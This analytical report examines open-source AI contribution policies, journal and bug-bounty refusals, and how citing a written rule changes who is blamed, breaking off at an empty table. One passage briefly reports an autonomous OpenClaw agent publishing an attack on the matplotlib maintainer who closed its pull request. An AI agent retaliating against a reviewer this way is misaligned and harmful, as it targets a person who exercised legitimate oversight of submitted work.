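# Written policies against AI-generated submissions and who is blamed for a refusal

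## What changes when a refusal rests on a written rule

Open-source software projects, scholarly journals and bug-bounty programs (which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws) all receive work from strangers and must refuse some of it. The *reviewer* is whoever decides, whether a software maintainer, journal editor, moderator or security analyst. Many of these institutions now have an AI contribution policy, a published set of rules on whether and how people may use AI in what they submit. A reviewer who applies such a policy can refuse a submission without giving an opinion of it. The refusal is then *depersonalized*, meaning that the stated reason is a rule that a group adopted.

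The policies are recent. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, a study of 281 policies, found 92 files devoted to AI rules among the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Of those files, 8 date from 2025 and 84 from 2026. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey of about 70 organizations by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, shows adoption accelerating since 2023.

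### Whose name the refused party sees

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. An outsider who wants a project to adopt a change edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the original. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, anyone with read access can comment on the proposal, and a reviewer can choose to comment, approve, or request changes. None of these rejects the proposal; to refuse it, a maintainer, who has authority to accept or refuse changes and is often a volunteer, closes the pull request without merging it. On a public project, anyone can read the pull request's timeline, which shows the closure and the account name of whoever made each entry.

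A refusal is usually short. Open Source Guides' *What does it mean to be a maintainer?*, a handbook for people who run open source projects, recommends thanking the contributor, explaining why the change does not fit, linking to any relevant documentation and closing the request, all in a sentence or two. It also recommends keeping project communication public wherever possible, so a maintainer who follows this advice refuses contributions publicly and under their own name.

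Journals work more slowly and in private. Skipper (2021), the editor in chief of *Nature*, explains in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* that an in-house editor there reads a paper first and rejects it if the evidence does not support the claims well enough. A refusal at this stage is called a *desk rejection*. Papers that pass go to outside experts, typically two or three, and the editor weighs their reports before deciding. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), makes the editor ultimately responsible for everything the journal selects and does not require the editor to send a manuscript out for review or follow the experts' recommendations.

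A rejected author sees few names. *Receiving the editor's decision* describes a typical letter, with stock text about the outcome, the editor's sign-off, and then the comments of an associate editor and the reviewers. Most journals covered by the Royal Society's *Peer review, editorial standards and processes* hide the reviewers' names from authors. Under Frontiers Partnerships' *Peer review*, authors do not learn who the handling editor was either. ICMJE tells editors not to disclose to outsiders even that a manuscript has arrived. Confidentiality can also make it harder for a journal to defend itself. Skipper noted that *Nature* finds it hard to refute false allegations about its decisions because it will not confirm that it received a given paper.

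Bug bounties fall somewhere between. HackerOne runs bounty programs for other organizations, and on the programs it manages, its own analysts *triage* incoming reports, which means they check whether the flaw is real, close the reports that fail and pass the rest to the organization. In *The View from the Other Side*, an analyst's account of the job, Pohekar writes that the reporter sees a handle with a small label beside it, such as "HackerOne triage" or "ABC staff". A handle can reveal so little that Pohekar asks reporters to stop writing "Sir" to analysts whose gender they cannot know. Reporters who disagree with a decision can take it to a mediation team.

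HackerOne also lowers a reporter's reputation, which starts at 100, by 5 points for a report closed as "Not Applicable" and by 10 for one closed as "Spam". *How Hai Triage Works* explains that an AI system examines each report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes of submission, and can close it without an analyst when it has enough information and confidence. The system's messages appear under the account @hackerone-agent, with the label "BOT".

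Of the people who refuse work in these three settings, then, the open-source maintainer is the easiest to find and to quote.

### Agents that submit work by themselves

Open source review procedures developed around human contributors. Hora and colleagues list the assumptions: a patch has a human author who understands it, someone can vouch for its authorship, and the contributor's effort will justify the scarce, often volunteer attention that reviewing takes. All of these are undermined by an AI agent, a system that takes actions online, such as opening pull requests or publishing posts, with little or no human approval of each step. The agent's *operator* is the person who set it up and runs it. Submissions from agents are already so common that GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* opens by telling maintainers that they have probably approved an agent's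 work without realizing it.

Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It connects a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to a user's files, email, web accounts and messaging apps. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that more than 360,000 GitHub users had starred it by May 2026, and ranks it sixth on the site five months after its first commit.

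Unlike a chatbot, such an agent persists. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several and describes how they work in *OpenClaw AI Agents*. Plain text files hold the agent's character and memory. SOUL.md sets out its personality and values, MEMORY.md keeps what it should retain between sessions, and daily logs record what happened. The agent can edit all of these files. A periodic wake-up, the "heartbeat", starts it about every 30 minutes even if nobody has written to it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* shows that the heartbeat has since become an ordinary scheduled job, but a standard setup still includes a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes. One of the lab's agents restored a crashed email connection at 3 a.m. without being asked.

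Most of what agents do with this freedom is dull, and some of it is welcome. The agent Kip runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and has its own GitHub account. In September 2026, *The Clawtributor* (Kip, 2026) reported Kip's first merged pull request to OpenClaw itself, which fixed a settings page where long names ran into the next column. Four more were awaiting review. *The Clawtributor* names Ben Welsh as Kip's operator.

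An agent can still act after a maintainer closes its pull request. It may have a record of the closure in its notes, a timer that will restart it within half an hour, and accounts it can publish from. In February 2026, one agent posted an attack on the maintainer who had closed its pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library.

### Two ways to refuse the same pull request

Suppose an agent opens a pull request that makes one function slightly faster and passes the tests. A maintainer who does not want it could reject it by writing "I don't think this is worth merging", or by writing "our policy does not accept this" and linking to the policy.

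A written rule changes what the submitter can argue about. A maintainer who says "I don't think this is worth merging" is giving a personal estimate of the submission's value. The submitter can try to change that estimate, and with it the outcome, by offering a better benchmark or pointing to a user who needs the speed. Such evidence is irrelevant when the maintainer says "our policy does not accept this". The submitter can still argue that the policy does not cover this case, which is a dispute about how the maintainer read it, or that the policy is a bad one, which is a dispute with everyone who adopted it.

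The idea that this second kind of refusal is easier on everyone is older than the quarrel over AI. Open Source Guides tells maintainers that having things written down "helps depersonalize situations" in which they must enforce their rules, and that a refusal citing the project's criteria comes across as less personal than one in which the maintainer admits to disliking the work. That is practitioners' advice about human contributors, offered without data. It also leaves open what exactly has become impersonal, because a refusal has at least three parts that can be personal or not:

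- the *ground*, meaning the reason that settles the case;
- the *voice*, meaning the name and wording under which the refusal reaches the submitter;
- the *hand*, meaning whoever or whatever carries it out, by closing the pull request, changing the status of the report or blocking the account.

When a maintainer closes a pull request and cites the policy, the reason for the refusal is impersonal, but the comment and the closure still appear under the maintainer's account. A later reader who does not follow the link to the policy sees one person turning another away.

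Journals tend to deliver personal judgments impersonally. An ordinary rejection rests on what an editor and a few experts thought of the work, but it arrives in stock phrases and unsigned reports. When HackerOne closes a report automatically, software both carries out and announces the closure, but the reason is still an assessment of that particular report. Vitest, a software testing tool, has a policy, quoted by Hora and colleagues, under which maintainers attach the label "maybe automated" to pull requests that appear to come entirely from an AI with no human involved. Software then closes these pull requests after three days unless a real person responds, so the closure is automatic but begins with a maintainer's suspicion.

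A few projects have gone further and removed the individual refusal. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes how the Ladybird web browser stopped accepting public pull requests while still welcoming bug reports and testing, and how Symfony Language Tools switched off its pull request page but kept its issue tracker open. Strangers cannot submit patches to either project, so maintainers do not have to turn them down. The terminal program Ghostty also restricts submissions, allowing pull requests only from people a maintainer has vouched for. But declining to vouch for a newcomer is a judgement of the person, which is arguably more personal than a low opinion of some code.

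Even with a written policy, the reason for a refusal is only partly impersonal. If a single maintainer wrote the policy last week and enforces it today, the rule comes from the same person as the refusal, and the submitter may well notice. A policy can also depend on the reviewer's judgement. If it lets maintainers close whatever looks to them like *AI slop*, low-quality AI output that is quick to produce in volume and slow to check, they can cite a rule but must still form an opinion of the work.

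### Blame and pressure

A written rule might help a reviewer in two separate ways. When the reviewer cites a policy, the refused party and onlookers may blame the policy and the group behind it instead of the reviewer. An agent or its operator may also have less reason to press the reviewer for a different decision or to punish the reviewer afterwards.

Pressure meant to change a decision (*instrumental* pressure) depends mainly on who can change it, rather than on who is blamed for it. A submitter who sincerely believes that the policy is at fault and that the maintainer is only doing a job still has a reason to pressure the maintainer if the maintainer can make an exception. Pressuring an analyst who has no power to reopen a closed report achieves nothing, even if everybody blames the analyst for closing it. Retaliation is different because it isn't meant to change the decision. A reviewer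 who can truthfully reply "I cannot alter this" gives people a reason to stop asking for a change, but not a reason to refrain from retaliating.

These mix in practice, as in a case that a journal brought to COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which involved a human author and no AI. An editor rejected a paper without outside review, after consulting a senior colleague. The author appealed, asked for detailed answers if the journal refused again, and cited a social media poll he had run on whether his paper or one the journal had recently published was more relevant to its readers. The editors rejected the paper again and gave no detailed reasons, because they considered his behaviour borderline bullying. Three weeks later he threatened a freedom of information request for the editors' correspondence and suggested that he would write about his experience. The appeal and the poll were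 plainly meant to get the decision reversed. It is unclear from the account whether the later threats were a last attempt at this or simply a way to punish the editors. Other cases look more like plain anger, such as the abusive email, mentioned in *Interacting with people during the review process*, that an associate editor of *Annals of Tourism Research* received after a desk rejection.

COPE's forum judged that the journal had acted correctly, and advised it to describe its appeals process clearly and to consider stating that the final decision rests with the editor. It also thought that explaining in more detail why the appeal failed might have calmed the dispute. That suggestion counts against citing a policy without further explanation, though it is one forum's opinion about one dispute. The dispute ended after the journal copied the author's senior colleague into its reply, and the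 colleague acknowledged that the behaviour was inappropriate and promised to deal with it. A maintainer dealing with an agent that has no named operator has no one to contact in this way.

The two questions are even more separate when agents are involved. People feel and assign blame, and experiments can measure it by asking them. What an OpenClaw agent does after a refusal depends on its model, its text files and its operator's instructions, and it can publish an accusation that no human reader finds convincing. The operator may not know that the refusal happened. Onlookers usually form their view after the accusation is public, so a maintainer can be targeted even if every onlooker ends up taking the maintainer's side.

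## What open-source rules forbid and how much they leave to judgement

A written policy settles a dispute only if the reviewer can tell whether it applies. Every rule requires the reviewer to establish some fact before refusing a submission, and some of these facts are much easier to check than others. GitHub shows on the page whether a pull request comes from one of a project's existing collaborators, but not whether a stranger had a chatbot write the code.

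Rules also differ in whether they consider a submission's quality. A *categorical* rule excludes a submission for what it is or who made it, however good it is. A *discretionary* rule sets a test, such as "low value", that a reviewer has to judge each time. The table sorts open-source projects' published AI rules by what a maintainer has to establish under each.

| Rule | What the maintainer must establish | Judgement left to the maintainer |
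|---|---|---|
| No AI-generated content | AI produced some of the submission | None about quality; a lot about origin, unless the contributor admits it |
| No autonomous agents | No person directed the submission | Little if the account declares itself an agent; otherwise a lot |
| Human in the loop | No person has read, understood and answered for the work | A lot, mostly about the contributor |
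| No AI on beginner issues | The issue carries the label, and AI did the work | None about the label; a lot about AI use |
| No outside pull requests | The account is not a collaborator's | None |
| No low-value submissions | The work is not worth the time it would take | Nearly all of it |

### Bans on AI-generated content

The *Code of Conduct* of Zig, a programming language, contains one of the widest bans. Contributors may not submit code or prose from a large language model (LLM), even paraphrased, or use a model to correct spelling, translate, brainstorm or look for bugs. People who would rather not write in English may post in their own language and let readers translate. yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, also forbids AI tools for every kind of contribution.

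A maintainer can apply such a ban without judging the code, but has to know how the contributor produced it. Much of what Zig forbids leaves no trace. A bug fix doesn't show, for example, whether its author first discussed the problem with a chatbot. In practice, maintainers apply the ban to contributors who admit to using AI or whom they suspect of using it.

Some projects reject contributions on suspicion alone. In May 2026, QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, still had a policy of declining any contribution if AI use was "either known or suspected". The wording appears in Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, a proposal to relax the policy. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, permits AI but rejects pull requests on suspicion that the contributor hid its use. Under rules like these, maintainers don't have to prove their suspicions, but they are left telling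 a stranger "I don't believe you wrote this", which may well hurt more than a low opinion of the code.

A ban can allow exceptions without leaving them to individual maintainers. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that the operating system NetBSD presumes LLM output to be "tainted code", which nobody may add without prior written approval from the project's core team. At QEMU, contributors could ask for an exception on the project's mailing list. Bonzini, in *docs/code-provenance*, described an informal procedure in which contributors explain what they want to use AI for and try to reach a consensus with the project on why they can credibly claim the right to submit the result. Under either arrangement, a maintainer who refuses a patch can truthfully tell the contributor to make the case for an exception elsewhere.

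### Rules about the person behind the submission

Many projects accept AI as a tool and object only to agents that submit work by themselves. Hora and colleagues quote such rules from the code editor Zed, Bitcoin Core (the main software for running Bitcoin), rust-analyzer (which helps editors interpret Rust code), and Starship (a customizable command-line prompt). Starship's rule mentions OpenClaw.

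A maintainer can tell that a submission came from an agent if the account is openly labelled as an agent's. Without a label, the maintainer has to guess, because an agent can post under its operator's account and a person can paste in an agent's work unread. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, avoid this problem by permanently banning accounts for bot-like behaviour, such as mass pull requests, "whether they belong to a human or not". GitHub records what an account did, so they can check for such behaviour without knowing who was behind it.

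A human-in-the-loop rule requires contributors to have read and understood their submission and to take responsibility for it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reproduces Ghostty's policy, under which people who cannot explain their changes without the help of AI should not contribute at all. To apply this, a maintainer has to question the contributor and judge the answers. That takes some of the time the rule was supposed to save, and the result depends on the maintainer's opinion of the contributor's competence.

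A rule's wording can require further judgements. Maintainers of Mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors, close pull requests from new contributors that are "mostly generated by LLMs with little human input". They can look up whether a contributor is new, but they have to estimate how much of the pull request an LLM generated and how much human input it had.

Some projects make their rules easier to apply by asking contributors for evidence. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires people who change how the code behaves to paste in logs of tests they ran on their own machine, and a maintainer can see at once whether the logs are there. Disclosure rules also shift work to the contributor, who must state whether and how AI helped. But many of these rules apply only to "significant" or "substantial" use, so someone must still judge what counts. The game engine Godot, by contrast, presumes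 that any change under 15 lines is trivial.

The database rqlite has one of the more discretionary policies. It lets maintainers use their own judgement to close, without comment, anything that "appears to be 'AI slop'".

### Rules that a maintainer can apply by looking

Projects often label easy issues so that newcomers can find a first task. Two of the policy changes collected by Hora and colleagues forbid AI on issues labelled both "E-easy" and "E-has-instructions". Anyone can see the labels, so contributors can't dispute whether the rule covers an issue, though they can still deny having used AI.

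PocketBase, a small database server, went further and let only existing collaborators open pull requests because of what its policy calls LLM spam. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes pull requests from outsiders and calls this a temporary measure until GitHub provides better ways to manage contributions. Ladybird and Symfony Language Tools, described above, made similar choices.

Other rules limit submissions without banning them. Kilo Code, an AI coding assistant, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at once. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, requires every pull request to address an issue already marked as ready for work. Both rules apply to people and agents alike, so maintainers can enforce them without working out who or what wrote the code.

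### How common the rules are

Hora and colleagues conducted the largest survey of these policies. They took the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), leaving out copies of other repositories, those with fewer than 100 recorded changes and those with no activity in 2026. They searched files devoted to AI policy, general contribution guidelines, and the configuration files that coding agents read. After they removed false hits by hand, 245 repositories remained. They then added 36 well-known projects and organizations, such as the Linux kernel and Zig, for a total of 281 policies.

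Three researchers each classified a third of the policies on six dimensions: code, communication, issues and security reports, disclosure, accountability, and human involvement. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 labels (90%).

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Only 15 policies (5.3%), including yt-dlp's, forbid AI for every kind of contribution. Many policies set conditions, with 67.3% requiring a high level of human involvement, 48.8% requiring disclosure, and 43.4% making the human contributor accountable for the work. Projects are stricter about comments and discussions, where 27.8% forbid AI and 13.9% permit it, so a project may accept AI-written code but forbid contributors from using AI to discuss it.

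These percentages cover only projects that have a policy. In the main sample, the search found a policy in about 12% of repositories, so most of the popular projects sampled had no AI rule that a maintainer could cite, or none that the search could find.

The survey also counted the countermeasures against AI slop that the policies mention:

| Countermeasure | Count | Share of 188 |
|---|---|---|
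| Close the pull request | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or external users | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Publicly denounce the user | 3 | 1.6% |

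The percentages are shares of the 188 countermeasures, not of projects. Closing pull requests is the most common measure, at 48.4%. If no policy contributed the same measure twice, about a third of the 281 threaten to close pull requests, and about one in eleven disallow autonomous agents. In the examples that Hora and colleagues give, the condition for closing is usually a matter of judgement. Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, closes "low-quality or unreviewed" AI content. Apache Flink, a system for processing data streams, closes pull requests that appear to be AI-generated and not refined by the author.

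Policies also change quickly. Hora and colleagues found that projects had already revised 51% of the 92 dedicated policy files at least once. Among the revised files, the median length rose from 45 lines to 50. Only 31 of the 196 recorded changes came with a clear explanation. The most common purposes were to tighten quality controls (8 changes) and clarify disclosure (7), while 3 changes restricted AI use further. A contributor may therefore have read an older version of a rule than the one the maintainer cites.

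### Why the surveys give different figures

Three studies put opposition to AI at 14.9%, 22% and 20.9%. The 22% comes from the earlier study by Hora and Robbes, published in May 2026, which found 118 policies among the 1,000 most-starred repositories. In that study, 78% of policies allowed AI, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a human in the loop.

Hora and colleagues treat the increase from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the two studies used different methods. The earlier study counted policies that "discourage" AI, including the social network Mastodon's statement that it did not generally encourage AI-assisted work, while the later one counted policies that forbid AI. The later study also searched the configuration files of coding agents, and projects that maintain such files probably already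 accept coding agents. It sampled twice as many repositories, too, and added 36 chosen by hand.

The figure of 20.9% comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied the policies of 67 projects as they stood in February 2026. They found 37 projects with AI rules among the 800 most-starred repositories, then followed links from those policies to 30 more. This method is good for finding unusual rules, but it favours policies that other projects cite, so it is a poor measure of how common each rule is. Yang and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate prevalence.

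They also sorted projects by the reasoning behind their policies, separately from what the policies permit. Forty projects accept AI work under conditions written specifically for it. Another 14 believe some AI input carries a risk that review cannot remove, and 13 hold all work to the same standard whatever tool produced it. The groups overlap in practice, as 43% of the 40 conditional projects also exclude some AI submissions outright, such as pull requests generated entirely by AI.

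All three studies find that most policies accept AI with conditions. None of them observed maintainers at work, so they cannot show how often anyone enforces the rules.

### Which reasons survive good code

A contributor whose AI-generated code is refused can always argue that the project should judge the code itself. The Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other projects, takes roughly this position. Its *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* says that open source has thrived by reviewing each contribution on its technical merits, and that developers should treat AI-generated code no differently. A project that bans AI only because it writes bad code can't answer this argument once the code is good. Bonzini acknowledges this problem for QEMU, writing that a blanket ban was easy to maintain while models rarely produced usable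 code but became harder to justify as they improved.

RedMonk groups the concerns behind the policies in its directory under quality, copyright and ethics. Maintainers also write about the time review takes and the need to train newcomers. Good code fully resolves only the concern about quality.

Maintainers have to read a patch to know whether it is good, and reading takes time. Bonzini argues that AI reduces the effort of producing patches but not of reviewing them, and may even make review harder, since the reviewer can no longer assume that the submitter thought through every line. The FastAPI project, which develops a Python web framework, calls low-effort AI submissions a denial-of-service attack on human effort.

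In September, Bennée (2026) wrote in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that slop in QEMU's bug tracker had become harder to recognize as reports grew more plausible. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Another report was nearly 4,000 words long and included its own testing program. The underlying problem was that QEMU aborts if someone feeds it corrupted data while moving a virtual machine. Bennée could not tell whether this was serious and thought an expert would have to look at it.

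The time that review takes is still a reason to restrict AI-generated submissions, even when the code is good, if they arrive faster than people can read them. But this argument is about volume, so it supports a cap on submissions better than a ban on AI. It would also be weaker if software could review the code. QEMU's developers have begun to experiment with using LLMs to sort bug reports, though a person still decides what to do about each one.

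**Copyright.** Contributors to QEMU sign a Developer's Certificate of Origin, which declares that they have the right to submit their code. A model can reproduce someone else's code from its training data without the user noticing, and this is a concern however good the code is. To address it, Bonzini offers evidence about the size of the legal risk. Projects that accept AI-assisted work had not run into serious legal trouble, and the software company Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable.

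Bonzini's proposal would allow AI for mechanical changes, tests, documentation and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, where the project could easily undo a copyright problem. Anything larger would need a maintainer's prior agreement. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that exception. Maydell argued that if the limit is meant to reduce the burden on maintainers, a maintainer can reasonably choose to accept the extra work. But if it is meant to contain the damage from code with copyright problems, Maydell said, the whole project should enforce it, whatever an individual maintainer thinks. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to judge that some code was too specific to QEMU to be an accidental copy.

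I think Maydell's distinction applies well beyond QEMU.

If a project bans AI-generated submissions over copyright concerns, each exception a maintainer grants weakens that justification and gives the next refused contributor a precedent to cite.

Zig's published rationale for its AI ban concerns people more than code. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026) explains that Zig's maintainers often spend more effort helping a newcomer finish a patch than they would spend writing it themselves, because most of a contributor's value comes later, once that person knows the code and has earned the team's trust. Cro compares this to poker, in which you play the person and not the cards. On this view, even a flawless first patch has little value if it doesn't come from someone who will become a better contributor.

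Cro says that critics who call the ban unenforceable because nobody can detect LLM use have missed the point. If the ban is mainly a guide to where maintainers should direct their attention, it can work even when detection is imperfect. But it does not help a maintainer who has to tell a particular contributor that the ban applies to them.

The argument also depends on how likely people who use LLMs are to become good contributors. Cro accepts that some could, but thinks it irrational to bet on them while so many people without that risk are available. That estimate reflects Zig's experience up to April 2026, which included patches that did not compile, first pull requests of 10,000 lines, and contributors who denied using an LLM and then relayed its mistakes in discussion. The estimate would change if people who use LLMs began to send good work and stay. The supply of other contributors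 may also be shrinking, since Hora and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents had reached close to 30% of GitHub projects by early 2026, and 76% of new ones.

Bennée shares the concern but supports a different rule. QEMU also relies on people who arrive to fix one annoyance and end up staying, yet it allows LLMs in its bug tracker, and Bennée is happy for people to use one to find a candidate for their first patch. The case for reserving beginner issues is stronger than the case for a general ban, because an easy issue is useful partly as practice, which newcomers lose even if an agent solves it perfectly.

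**Ethics.** Some projects want their software to be made by people. Hora and Robbes quote copyparty, a file server that advertises itself as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software". A commitment like this doesn't depend on how good models are. It may not persuade a contributor who doesn't share it, but it leaves little room for argument over individual cases.

### Bans that projects have reconsidered

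Hora and colleagues found that NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, had replaced its policy's ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding agents.

Libreboot, a project whose firmware starts a computer before the operating system loads, dropped its total ban on AI code in November 2026. According to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026), founder Lhehaa Rhoeow called the ban unrealistic because Libreboot builds on coreboot, which accepts AI-assisted work. Libreboot was therefore already distributing such code, and removing it all would have taken more people than the project has.

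Libreboot remains hostile to generative AI, but it has replaced its ban with the aim of reducing AI use case by case. Rhoeow plans to include new code that replaces a proprietary Intel component, if the code is good enough, despite suspecting that its developers used AI. The ethical commitment to free software outweighed the one against AI. Rhoeow must now judge how useful such code is and what it would replace, whereas under the ban AI origin was enough to exclude it.

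In autumn 2026, nyalldawson proposed changing the AI policy of QGIS, a mapping program, to a strict "NOT ALLOWED" (*Add QEP428*, 2026).

### What a project gives up for a simpler refusal

A categorical rule spares maintainers most judgements about merit, but it also excludes good work. Libreboot is a small example. Linuxiac reports that the project removed support for a ThinkPad laptop driver after an AI-generated fix had repaired problems with its wireless functions. Users now have to set battery charging limits by hand instead of automatically through that driver.

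Bun, another program for running JavaScript, is a better-known but less clear example. Its developers maintain their own version of Zig, which they changed to make Bun compile four times faster. Willison (2026) quotes them saying that, because of Zig's ban, they did not plan to offer the change to Zig. A Zig core contributor then explained that Zig would not have accepted the patch anyway, because the feature had implications for the language itself. The ban may not have deprived Zig of anything in this case, but it did spare Zig's maintainers from having to refuse the patch, since Bun's developers applied the rule to themselves.

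Discretionary rules, by contrast, let maintainers accept a good patch from anyone, however the contributor made it. Yang and colleagues quote the maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a collection of command-line settings, who say they care about accountability and have no interest in policing tools. When maintainers refuse a patch under such rules, though, they have to say that the work is not good enough or not worth their time, and the contributor can dispute that.

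A categorical ban on AI content still requires judgement, but about a patch's origin rather than its quality. The rule settles the matter if the contributor admits to using AI, but if the contributor denies it, the maintainer must either accept the patch or accuse someone of lying. A strict ban also gives people who use AI a reason to hide it. Rules that permit limited AI use and require disclosure, such as the one Bonzini proposed, weaken that reason. A maintainer can also check Bonzini's 20-line limit without offending the contributor.

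A project can relieve its maintainers of nearly all judgement only if its rules test something everyone can see, such as the number of open pull requests or the status of an account. Such rules are the easiest to apply, but they also exclude the most, since they turn away careful human work along with slop. PocketBase softens the effect by inviting outsiders to open an issue that links to their own copy of the code. A maintainer can then adopt the fix or leave it alone without having to close a pull request.

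## How a reviewer applies the rule to a pull request

LLVM is a collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. The project has a human-in-the-loop rule and a written procedure for maintainers who think someone has broken it. Its *AI Tool Use Policy* lets contributors use any tools, but they must read and review everything a model generated before they ask anyone else to, and they must be able to answer questions about it. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval and forbids using AI tools to fix issues labelled "good first issue".

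LLVM adopted the policy in January 2026. According to the accompanying notice, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, nuisance contributions had always existed, but the project had managed without a formal ban on them until LLMs increased their volume during 2025.

Suppose a stranger opens a pull request to LLVM with 400 new lines of code. The description is several screens of headings and bullet points, and it doesn't mention AI. Someone has to notice this, decide that the policy covers it, reply, perhaps label it, and perhaps call in a moderator. LLVM has standardized the wording of the reply and given the last step to other people, but one maintainer still has to decide whether the policy applies.

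### Noticing it

LLVM's procedure starts when "a maintainer judges" that a contribution breaks the policy. In practice, the first person to suspect AI is whoever happens to look at the pull request, and they usually see the description first.

LLVM's developers discussed an early version of the policy in autumn 2025, in a public request for comments, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*. One developer said AI-written descriptions usually have multiple headings, bullet points, emojis and very little information for their length, and would reject a pull request with such a description as slop without looking at the code. In a later thread on a revised draft, another participant complained of "giant walls of text" that were easy to recognize but hard to push back on, because the objection felt subjective.

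These are all signs of AI-written prose, but the policy is mainly about whether a person has reviewed the work. It strongly recommends that contributors write their own descriptions, but lets them use tools for translation and copy-editing. A maintainer who relies on these signs could suspect someone who wrote all 400 lines by hand and then asked a chatbot to fix the English in the description, and would overlook someone who never read the code but typed two plain sentences above it.

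### What disclosure changes

A contributor can spare the maintainer this guesswork by saying how they made the patch. LLVM expects contributors to disclose any substantial amount of tool-generated content, for example by adding a line that begins "Assisted-by:" to the message for a *commit* (a recorded change to the code). A maintainer who sees that line can refer to it when asking whether the contributor reviewed the output, instead of having to raise the subject of AI first.

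Projects differ on what contributors should disclose and where. Of the 105 disclosure locations that Hora and colleagues counted in policies, 68 were the pull request's description and 28 were the commit message. Some coding agents automatically add a "Co-authored-by" line to commits, but Requests tells contributors to remove any that credit an LLM and to take ownership of every line of code. The Linux kernel stopped requiring the model's name to avoid giving proprietary software companies free advertising. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a missing label means a contributor is hiding something, especially if the contributor is used to another project's rules.

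It is unclear how many people comply. According to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, about half of all pull requests to Ghostty, which Hashimoto created, carried an AI disclosure within weeks of the project requiring one.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) report a much lower figure in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. They searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, either with a label or by changing the title. After removing false hits by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. They could still read 1,779 of these when they classified them. Contributors had disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of cases, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%.

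The two figures measure different things. Ghostty's covers every pull request to one project with a strict disclosure rule. Raskin and colleagues studied only submissions that maintainers had already condemned, in projects with varying rules, and some submitters may have had nothing to disclose. The 1.6% is still useful because it shows that, when asked plainly, submitters sometimes admit AI use that a maintainer could otherwise only guess at.

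Some projects, such as Deno, let maintainers act on suspicion, without an admission from the contributor. The maintainers of DuckDB, a database, may hide or close without notice any comments they believe AI wrote. The Carpentries (2026), which runs programming workshops and develops lessons for them, encourages its maintainers to deprioritize or reject contributions they suspect of breaking its AI policy. It also asks them to label work they believe contains AI output.

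Rules of this kind put the contributor in the weaker position, because it is hard to prove that you did *not* use a chatbot. Contributors can prove other things, such as that they ran the code. The bot that screens submissions to Refined GitHub, a browser extension, responds to suspected AI pull requests by asking contributors to include a screenshot or video if they are human and tested the change. An honest contributor can supply this evidence of care whatever tools they used.

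### How often a maintainer might be wrong

Deciding that a pull request is AI-made is the weakest point in the procedure. Raskin and colleagues recorded the reasons maintainers gave for marking or closing each pull request. Maintainers pointed to a direct trace, such as a commit that an AI had signed or a message it had left in the code, in only 7 cases. In 117 cases their reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and bots gave the same reason in 54.

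Raskin and colleagues could not calculate an error rate from their data because they accepted the maintainers' verdicts and had no independent record of how the contributors had worked. They warn that maintainers may have confused AI output with weak work by inexperienced people. That mistake would harm a project such as LLVM, which wants to train newcomers.

Authors protested in 4.1% of cases, or about 73. Some questioned the decision or asked the maintainer to reopen the pull request, some said they had used no AI, and some lashed out. Raskin and colleagues take the low number of protests as partial reassurance that maintainers were mostly right. This reassurance is weak because a wrongly accused newcomer may leave without protesting. A denial doesn't settle who is telling the truth either, since a person who did use AI may also deny it and the public thread rarely contains evidence of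 how the author worked.

A hypothetical project shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose it receives 1,000 pull requests a year from outsiders, each from a different contributor, and its maintainers refuse any that look AI-generated. They recognize 80% of the AI-generated pull requests, but they also mistake a share *f* of the human-written ones for AI work. This share is the *false-positive rate*. If a share *a* of all the pull requests is AI-generated, the maintainers wrongly refuse 1,000 × (1 − *a*) × *f* people.

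| False-positive rate | People wrongly refused if 10% of pull requests are AI-generated | People wrongly refused if 50% are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
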